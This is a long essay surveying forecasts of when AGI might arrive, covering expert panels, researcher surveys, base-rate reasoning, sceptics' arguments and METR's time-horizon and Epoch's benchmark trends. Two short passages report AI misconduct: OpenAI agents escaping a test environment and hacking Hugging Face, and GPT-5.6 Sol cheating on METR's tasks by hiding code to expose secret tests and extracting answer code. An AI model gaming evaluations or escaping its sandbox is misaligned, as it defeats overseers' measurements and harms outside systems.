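A common complaint about panels is that they change their minds too slowly. In 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to rate how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale of technologies, where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants ended within one point of their first answer.

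A panelist could have moved their date later and then earlier, ending up near the original answer without ignoring new evidence. People who follow AI closely changed direction during those months. FutureSearch found that several prominent forecasters, including Amodei and the superforecaster Peter Wildeford, moved their AGI dates later during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone it tracked who updated moved their dates earlier.

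A more serious problem is that the AGI forecast is now half a year old. The institute's next round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered the harms AI might do instead, so the 2050 and 2047 medians predate METR's November report on Anthropic. There were already signs that the panel was underestimating progress. Three days before the spring survey closed, METR published a result for an Anthropic model that roughly matched the panel's median forecasts for the end of the year.

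The panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion may need revising too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. That would triple the pace of progress, and METR estimated a doubling at Anthropic. If METR is right, one company is already a fair part of the way to a speed-up that superforecasters thought very unlikely.

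The panels may also not include the right people. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading laboratories. Laboratory staff, like their bosses, have seen unreleased models but also have a stake in fast progress. Their views seem to deserve extra weight on what AI can do now, but it is much less obvious that they know how long the last occupations will take to automate.

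### Every task or every job

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest surveys of people who publish AI research. Respondents give either years or probabilities, depending on the version of the question, without the long justifications that LEAP's panelists write. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. Its headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

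The surveys ask about AGI in two ways. One question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. The other is when every occupation will be fully automatable. The latest responses are from December 2024, though AI Impacts didn't publish them until September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) sets them beside the earlier results for tasks. These are the years in which the average chance reached 50%:

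| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap makes little sense. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date in the right-hand column should therefore never be later than the one in the left-hand column, but in 2024 it was 56 years later. Respondents normally see only one of the questions, so they don't get the chance to notice the contradiction.

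Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey* quotes the survey's organisers, who thought that if the two questions refer to the same event, the difference "would seem to be a framing effect", meaning that the wording changed people's answers. Zvi suggests that some respondents may have expected society to keep at least one job for humans whatever machines could do. That might explain part of the difference, but the question was only whether machines *could* do the jobs. Perhaps "task" makes people think of what AI is already good at, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a priest. According to Portfolio, the organisers still don't know why the gap is so large.

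Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 results in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the earlier date, for tasks, had been getting far more press coverage than the later one, for occupations. He merged the two sets of answers and got a median of 2073. This is fairer than choosing whichever date suits the story, but it doesn't resolve the inconsistency between the answers. Neither 2042 nor 2098 deserves much trust as a date if a change of wording can move the answer by more than half a century.

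The surveys still show how unsure researchers are. In 2023, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A respondent with a late median could therefore agree that AGI by 2029 was a serious possibility.

AI Impacts sent its latest questionnaire to 19,874 addresses. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. All of them had published in 2023 in one of six leading journals or conferences. Frontier AI companies now publish less in those places, so the organisers think these companies' staff are probably under-represented, which would make the forecast dates too late. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys like this may include too many people who are optimistic about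 the field's potential, which would make the dates too early. Knowing how AI works also does not make somebody good at predicting its progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that AI experts underestimated progress on benchmarks by even more than professional forecasters did.

The strongest evidence that these dates are too late may be that they have only moved earlier. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to guess which way their next revision will go, because if they can, they should make it now. The date for tasks was 2061 in AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, and it has moved earlier in every survey since. Three moves aren't many, but it would be odd to bet that a survey taken today would give a date later than 2042.

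A newer but tiny poll produced much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training, which is a much easier target than every occupation. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. In total, 66% thought that AGI already existed or would within five years, yet 52.4% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of the sample must therefore have given both answers. These respondents may think that the breakthrough has already happened or expect it very soon, or perhaps they didn't think very hard about the questions.

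### Counting the years without AGI

Forecasters can work without anyone's opinion of AI by using a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. If one winter in ten has brought a flood, 10% is a sensible first guess at the chance of a flood next winter, before anyone looks at the weather forecast.

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, and have gone 70 years without success. Plenty of things happen for the first time, so the chance of success next year must be above zero, but dividing zero successes by 70 years gives zero. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a method that amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After *n* failures in a row, the chance of success on the next try is then 1/(*n* + 2).

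With 70 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. To get the chance over three years, multiply the chances of failing in each year:

71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 = 71/74

That is a 96% chance of no AGI, which leaves about a 4% chance that it arrives within three years, or by about the end of 2029. By the same rule, the chance doesn't reach 50% for another 71 years.

The rule gives implausibly high chances when there are few failures on record. In 1956, with none, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year. Tom Davidson addressed this in a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors". A prior is a forecast made before looking at the detailed evidence, and his were semi-informative because they used a little general knowledge, such as how often ambitious research projects succeed. Among other changes, he chose a more believable chance for the first year. If that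 chance is 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 2, 70 years of failure leave about a 0.8% chance of AGI in the next three years.

Davidson's other change, which raises the forecast, was to count growth in the number of researchers and in computing power as attempts, in addition to calendar years. Years alone are a poor measure of effort, because AI had a handful of researchers in 1956 and now has many thousands, with vastly more computing power.

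A simplified version counts only computing power and returns to Laplace's rule, so that the result can be compared with the 4% from counting calendar years. If the computing power used to train the largest AI systems doubled every 20 months until 2010 and has doubled every six months since, there have been about 32 doublings in each period, or 64 failed attempts in all. At the recent pace, the next three years will contain six more. The chance that all six fail is 65/71, which leaves an 8.5% chance of AGI, about twice the calendar-year figure.

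The result depends on computing power continuing to grow. If it doubled only once in the next three years, the chance would fall to 1.5%, lower than the estimate based on calendar time. A slowdown of the kind Ord expects would therefore lower this type of forecast considerably. Davidson combined several ways of counting, and his own central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

The obvious objection to base rates is that they ignore what AI can already do. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the best systems in 2023 could only do AI research tasks that take human experts seconds, and they can now do ones that take hours or days. Laplace's rule would give the same 4% if they could still do nothing. Davidson left such evidence out on purpose because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust.

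The adjustment can be made by converting the 4% chance to odds of about 3 to 71. If the progress of the last few years is ten times more likely in a world where AGI is at most three years away than in one where it is further off, the odds become 30 to 71, or a chance of about 30%. Starting from 8.5% instead would give 48%, but that partly counts the same thing twice, since much of the visible progress came from the extra computing power. The whole disagreement is then about how large the multiplier should be. Karpathy's experience with cars suggests that AI could look much as it does now and still be a decade away from AGI. Somebody who agrees with him might multiply the original odds by two instead of ten, which gives a chance of 8%.

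## The case that there is no finish to forecast, or that current methods cannot reach it

Nearly all the forecasters above assume that AGI hasn't arrived, that more work of the current kind could produce it, and that its arrival will matter. Some well-informed people reject one of those assumptions. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus doubt that current methods can produce AGI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think its arrival would change very little in itself. A few scholars and executives say AGI is already here.

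### What language models might lack

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks this teaches a machine too little about how the world works. According to the summary of OraCore's *Why Jensen Huang Is Wrong About AGI Being Achieved*, he holds that scaling up language models alone won't produce human-level intelligence, and that AI needs world models. A world model is an internal picture of how things behave, which lets an animal or a machine predict what an action will do before trying it. A toddler who has dropped enough cups, for example, expects the next one to fall. LeCun wants machines to learn such models largely from video and other sensory data, and he left Meta to found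 a company that is trying to do this.

In January 2022 LeCun gave the podcaster Lex Fridman an example of the limits of learning from text. He said even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn that when you push a table, the things on it move too, because he thought this was too obvious for anyone to write down. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023.

He has also argued that a language model's errors compound as it writes. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a small chance *e* of introducing an error from which the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is right about once in 22,000 attempts.

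The weakness of this argument is its assumption that a model can never recover from a mistake. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92, using 2.6 billion tokens. Even if the agents wrote only a hundredth of those tokens, with an error rate of one in a million, their chance of making no errors would have been about one in 200 billion. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, found plenty wrong with Google's account. The "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, and Google released neither the code nor any check on whether the agents had copied an existing system. But they accept that the project adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Agents must therefore be recovering from many of their mistakes.

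Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on those that don't. More data makes more cases familiar, but unfamiliar ones keep arising. He favors combining neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, as in ordinary computer programs. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into an idea he had long thought unlikely to work, and that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI.

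The word "pure" matters there because AI companies now also train their models by trial and error and let them write and run programs. If such a system succeeds, Marcus could fairly say that it succeeded partly by using symbols.

His argument about reliability is better supported. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. If one always fails at the same tasks, its owner can give those to somebody else, but if the other fails at different tasks every day, a person has to check all its work.

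### The games that were supposed to be hard

Marcus's claim about unfamiliar cases got an unusually direct test in 2026. In March the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people can solve all the games.

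AI models were hopeless at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Then, in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two versions of the harness, which is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves:

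| Harness | Score with reasoning switched off | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write | 35.2% | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter: the model also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses long histories | 96.7% | 99.9% |

The 99.9% score spread quickly, often beside the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls this comparison unfair because Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%, still a large improvement. OpenAI had already complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the standard harness made its models look worse than they were.

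The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing different companies' models, but 99.9% seems more relevant to whether AI can learn an unfamiliar game, because people remember their earlier moves when they play. ARC Prize believes, however, that a future AGI should be able to manage with only written notes when its memory is wiped between moves.

Astra also learned efficiently. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the test's designers, who had guessed that AI would still need far more exploration than people after it learned to finish the games.

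All this makes the broad version of Marcus's argument hard to defend, since a system built around a language model learned games it hadn't seen before faster than most people do. A narrower version can still be defended, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize itself warns that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

The results are awkward for LeCun too. While playing, Astra wrote itself compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next, which ARC Prize calls symbolic world models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes another test in his newsletter. An AI agent gets a sample of unknown material, a simulator of how heat moves through it and a few experiments to run. Sometimes the simulator leaves out real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides, and nobody tells the agent. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude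 Fable 5.2 coped reliably with this at their default settings. A system that can tell when its simulator is wrong has at least some idea of how heat behaves. LeCun could reply that both tests provide neat descriptions in symbols or numbers, which a system working in a messy kitchen would not have.

If, by 2029, a system built around a language model could control a robot and learn unfamiliar household jobs about as quickly as a person, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. But his claim doesn't include a test like this, and because it is about language models "alone", he could say that the successful system was no longer just a language model.

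In December 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI wouldn't be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is reasonable, because three of them call for Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, and AI would have to manage at least one of those to reach eight. Marcus could therefore win even if AGI had arrived by then, though it's hard to see how he could lose if it hadn't.

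Marcus also helped write a definition of AGI that divides intelligence into ten areas and scores AI against a well-educated adult. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* A score near 100% before 2030 would be difficult for Marcus to dismiss.

### An arrival that changes nothing on the day

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. Their argument doesn't require AI to stop improving. They call their view a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat the technology.

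The argument distinguishes several steps that the term "AGI" tends to blur. A laboratory invents a more capable model, somebody turns it into a useful product, and people adopt the product. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, gives the example of a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and the effort of persuading law firms to use the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor divide adoption further in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. Individuals can learn new habits fairly predictably, but organisations and laws may also have to change, which can take much longer. A more capable model does little to speed up either process. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everybody can see the harm caused by the delay.

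AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable finish, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and the consequences were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI. They say businesses and governments should do nothing differently the day after a company announces that it has built AGI.

They also distinguish capability, how well a system solves the tasks it's given, from power, how much it can change the world around it. People decide how much power to grant. An AI that designs better medical trials than any human still can't outperform a medical researcher at the whole job if nobody lets it run large experiments on patients. Whether an AI meets OpenAI's charter definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, therefore depends partly on the society in which it operates,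 and no laboratory test can establish it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will only be able to identify AGI in retrospect.

None of this implies that AGI is far off. In 2025 the two wrote that it wasn't crazy to call OpenAI's o3 model AGI, though they attributed this more to the term than to o3. Someone could agree with them and still expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but would have to give up the idea that the economy will look very different soon afterwards.

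The argument is weakest inside AI companies. A company that builds a better automated researcher can use it immediately, without persuading a profession to adopt it or waiting for a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI research has its own bottlenecks, such as the cost of computing, the slow collection of real-world data and researchers' tendency to crowd into fashionable ideas. They also think that most limits on what AI can do in the world lie outside the AI, so improving its design won't remove them. But they concede that they're more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself recursively, so METR's findings at Anthropic should worry them more than any benchmark result.

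AI can also cause harm without going through most of the stages. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts the argument that AI is a normal technology when it comes to jobs, but not when it comes to risks. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, and hope that stronger defences will protect against attacks. In July 2026, as Information Age recounts, some of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, although nobody had decided to grant them that power.

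Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will take decades, so they would be badly wrong if AI were doing most remote office work by the end of 2029. Better models by then wouldn't refute them, since they say that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. When the *AI 2027* forecasters ask them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will be pretty much like 2025. They accept that they could be wrong, and think that if they are, they'll probably be completely wrong. But they regard dated scenarios as meaningful only to people who already expect superintelligence, so they are unlikely to agree to a deadline for testing their prediction.

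They have made two narrower predictions that a researcher could test before then. The first is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly those working in teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. The second is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers wouldn't disprove the second prediction, because giving to charity needn't be against the giver's interests.

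### The claim that AGI is already here

The most careful version of this claim appeared in *Nature* in February. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, and their answer is yes. They start from the assumption that humans have general intelligence, and propose judging machines as people judge each other, by what they can do. Erika Johnson, in a summary for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence:

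- ordinary literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what the Turing test demands;
- expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields;
- revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few humans ever make.

On this account, the best language models have reached the first two levels. Chen and colleagues cite a Turing test reported in March 2025, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. They argue that AI doesn't need to reach the third level, because almost nobody would say that a person who has never revolutionised physics lacks general intelligence. They accuse sceptics of always predicting that AI will fail at the next step beyond its latest achievement.

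The novelist Robin Sloan had reached a similar conclusion in January, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Sloan argued that earlier AI systems each served one purpose, whereas language models turned out to serve countless purposes, and that "general" is the key word in AGI.

The history of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the accusation about sceptics is partly fair. But *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which isn't obviously the same thing. Exams also tell you different things about people and machines. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly remember what a client asked for last week, but an AI has to be tested for that separately. Researchers at Google DeepMind, whose proposal Kahn describes, would call a system AGI only if it at least matched the median adult in all ten of the mental faculties they list. In March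 they thought AI was still well behind people at learning from experience, long-term memory and understanding social situations.

Jensen Huang's version is looser. He runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. In March, Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang said, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. He gave no example of a company that an AI had built. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he imagines an agent launching an app that succeeds for a few months and then dies, and puts the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

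On 6 September, after the release of Astra, Huang posted that "AGI has arrived", this time without defining it, and credited Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, which he obviously did. Huang has also been inconsistent about the milestone, having called it senseless in a recent earnings call, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

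OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious, pointing to ARC-AGI-3 and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". But ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it had said when it launched the games that a perfect score wouldn't prove this. It is therefore hard to accuse ARC Prize of changing its standard after Astra's score. Altman told an interviewer that AGI was "sort of" here, or close, but that declaring it would have no significance. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of such declarations.

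Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If much newer systems still have a long list of such failures in 2029, that would embarrass anyone who said in 2026 that AI already had human-level general intelligence. Chen and colleagues probably wouldn't accept the list as a refutation, because they think general intelligence comes in degrees and doesn't require competence at everything. Huang accepted Fridman's test, so he'll have been wrong by the one definition he agreed to if no AI has built a billion-dollar company by the end of 2029.

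Even if Chen and colleagues are right about the term "generally intelligent", that does not answer the question about 2029. An AI may deserve the term, as an ordinary adult does, and still be unable to match skilled people across most cognitive work.

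## How fast the competing laboratories are moving, and how close together they are

Many forecasts of general AI by 2029 rely on METR's chart of time horizons, first published in March 2025. The trend is so steep that extending it by a few years implies models that can complete projects that take people months. The main alternative measure is Epoch AI's ECI, which gives each model a single score. On both measures, the leading laboratories are improving quickly and are close together. But the newest models are too good for METR's original tasks, so the latest results on its chart are the least reliable.

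### From a stopwatch to a trend

AI models usually master a benchmark within a few years, which makes it useless for tracking long trends. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no single test had questions easy enough for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR solved this by combining several tests and rating every task by how long it takes a person.

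*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes three seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks without such times, the researchers estimated how long the work would take.

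Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 80%, and in the original study it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours succeeds at two-hour tasks 80% of the time and at 50-hour tasks 20% of the time.

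A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person ten hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies among ten-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

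The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. These are some of METR's estimates, most of them as rounded by Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
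| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

These points lie close to a straight line on a scale where each step up is a doubling, so the horizon has been doubling at a fairly regular pace. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, for models from 2019 to early 2025.

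The trend is steeper when measured from a later starting date. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time for the most recent models was 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revision, notes that starting a year earlier gives a doubling time of about four months. Over one year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3, a four-month one by 8 and an 89-day one by 17.

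Part of the trend might come from the way METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AI models' results on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. It found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

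This makes the recent speed-up look more impressive. The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, where most of the easy stretch lies. Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 it doubled about every three and a half months, on the part of the scale where Fithian's analysis suggests that each doubling takes real improvement.

The human completion times are another source of error. People who know a piece of software can fix it far faster than outsiders, and in one of METR's experiments contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in these times would affect the results. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler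 couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to better people. If METR did, their quick times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, which would distort the trend.

For forecasts about 2029, an error in the doubling time matters far more than an error in today's horizon. With a four-month doubling time, being wrong about today's horizon by a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast by about five months, while being wrong about whether the doubling time is four months or seven can move it by years.

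### Past the end of the ruler

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month and 2,000 hours a year. Going from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, and going to 2,000 takes seven. Counting from April 2026, an AI would reach those horizons on these dates:

| Doubling time | A work-month (167 hours) | A work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months: February 2027 | 20 months: December 2027 |
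| 4 months | 14 months: June 2027 | 28 months: August 2028 |
| 7 months | 24 months: April 2028 | 49 months: May 2030 |

Only one of the six dates falls after 2029. Kwa and colleagues, extrapolating from models available in early 2025, projected that the work-month would be reached between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even the slowest pace now gives a date early in that range.

All these dates assume a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from a worker. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks at four hours. Starting from four hours adds two doublings, which moves the work-year to June 2028, April 2029 or July 2031. The work would still consist of tidy software problems with definite answers, so this would be a much narrower achievement than AGI.

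The starting value of 16 hours is a lower bound. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it had almost run out of them. Just five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A few lucky or unlucky results on those five can change the estimate enormously. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from five hours to 66.

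Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and writes about AI timelines, estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon was about 40 hours. He used Anthropic's own capability scores to predict METR's results. If he was right, every date in the table moves four to nine months earlier. But he used the same method to predict an 80% horizon of about six hours, which he said would amount to six months of progress in two months, and Naam's figure is four hours. The 80% horizon is probably the better guide for now, because METR has many more tasks of that length.

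Todd reports that many people expect the doublings to speed up, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. One of his readers replied that people don't work this way, since a junior programmer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily ready to lead a project of a million lines of code.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts the opposite, a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Since 2024, companies have made rapid gains by increasing reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. They could expand it very quickly only while it took up a small part of their computing budget. The argument is sensible and resembles Toby Ord's, but nothing METR has published in 2026 shows the slowdown yet.

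### What METR has measured since May

METR added no model to its public chart between Mythos Preview on 8 May and late August. In June it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the old suite, but caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the answer (METR, 2026). Sol's time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts, and METR trusts neither value. At a four-month doubling time, going from the lower value to the higher would take about a year and a half.

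In July METR tried measuring money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a human expert would achieve equal improvements. The AI is better value on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. Each further 1% reduction took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at the hourly rate METR assumed.

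Six AI models could then spend up to $10,000 per run trying to beat the volunteers' record from March. GPT-5 made no gain that held up when checked, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. The cost of the human work is very uncertain, and the contest is one narrow problem that people had already worked on for two years. Still, a measure like this isn't limited by the length of its longest task, and a horizon of hundreds of thousands of dollars would be hard to dismiss.

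By September METR no longer relied on the old suite. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on five tasks, including a budget version of the same contest and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, though the models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. The update therefore supports extending the trend for programming, but gives much less reason to extend it to other office work.

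### One score from many tests

The ECI combines scores from 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count, even though different models have been tested on different ones, and it doesn't need data on how long people take to do the tasks. The calculation gives each model a number for its ability and each benchmark two numbers, one for its difficulty and one for how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer searches for the numbers that best reproduce the real scores.

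This works because the benchmarks overlap. Here are three invented models, of which A and C have never taken the same test:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | not taken | 50% |

The ECI uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as METR. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty. In the simplest version, it scores about 88% when it is two units above the test and about 12% when it is two units below. Model A is therefore level with the easy test, and B is two units above it. B is also two units below the hard test, and C is level with the hard test, so C must be four units above A. With dozens of tests and far more models, a computer finds the values that best fit all the results. Epoch then rescales the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

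A point on the ECI has no meaning of its own, but Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Outsiders estimated Mythos Preview's score at about 161, which Todd thought was slightly too high. That is a gain of 11 points in the eight months after GPT-5, which by this rule implies one doubling every three and a half to four months, about the same pace as in the recent part of METR's chart. Epoch also dates the start of the faster trend to early 2024, which makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks created the speed-up.

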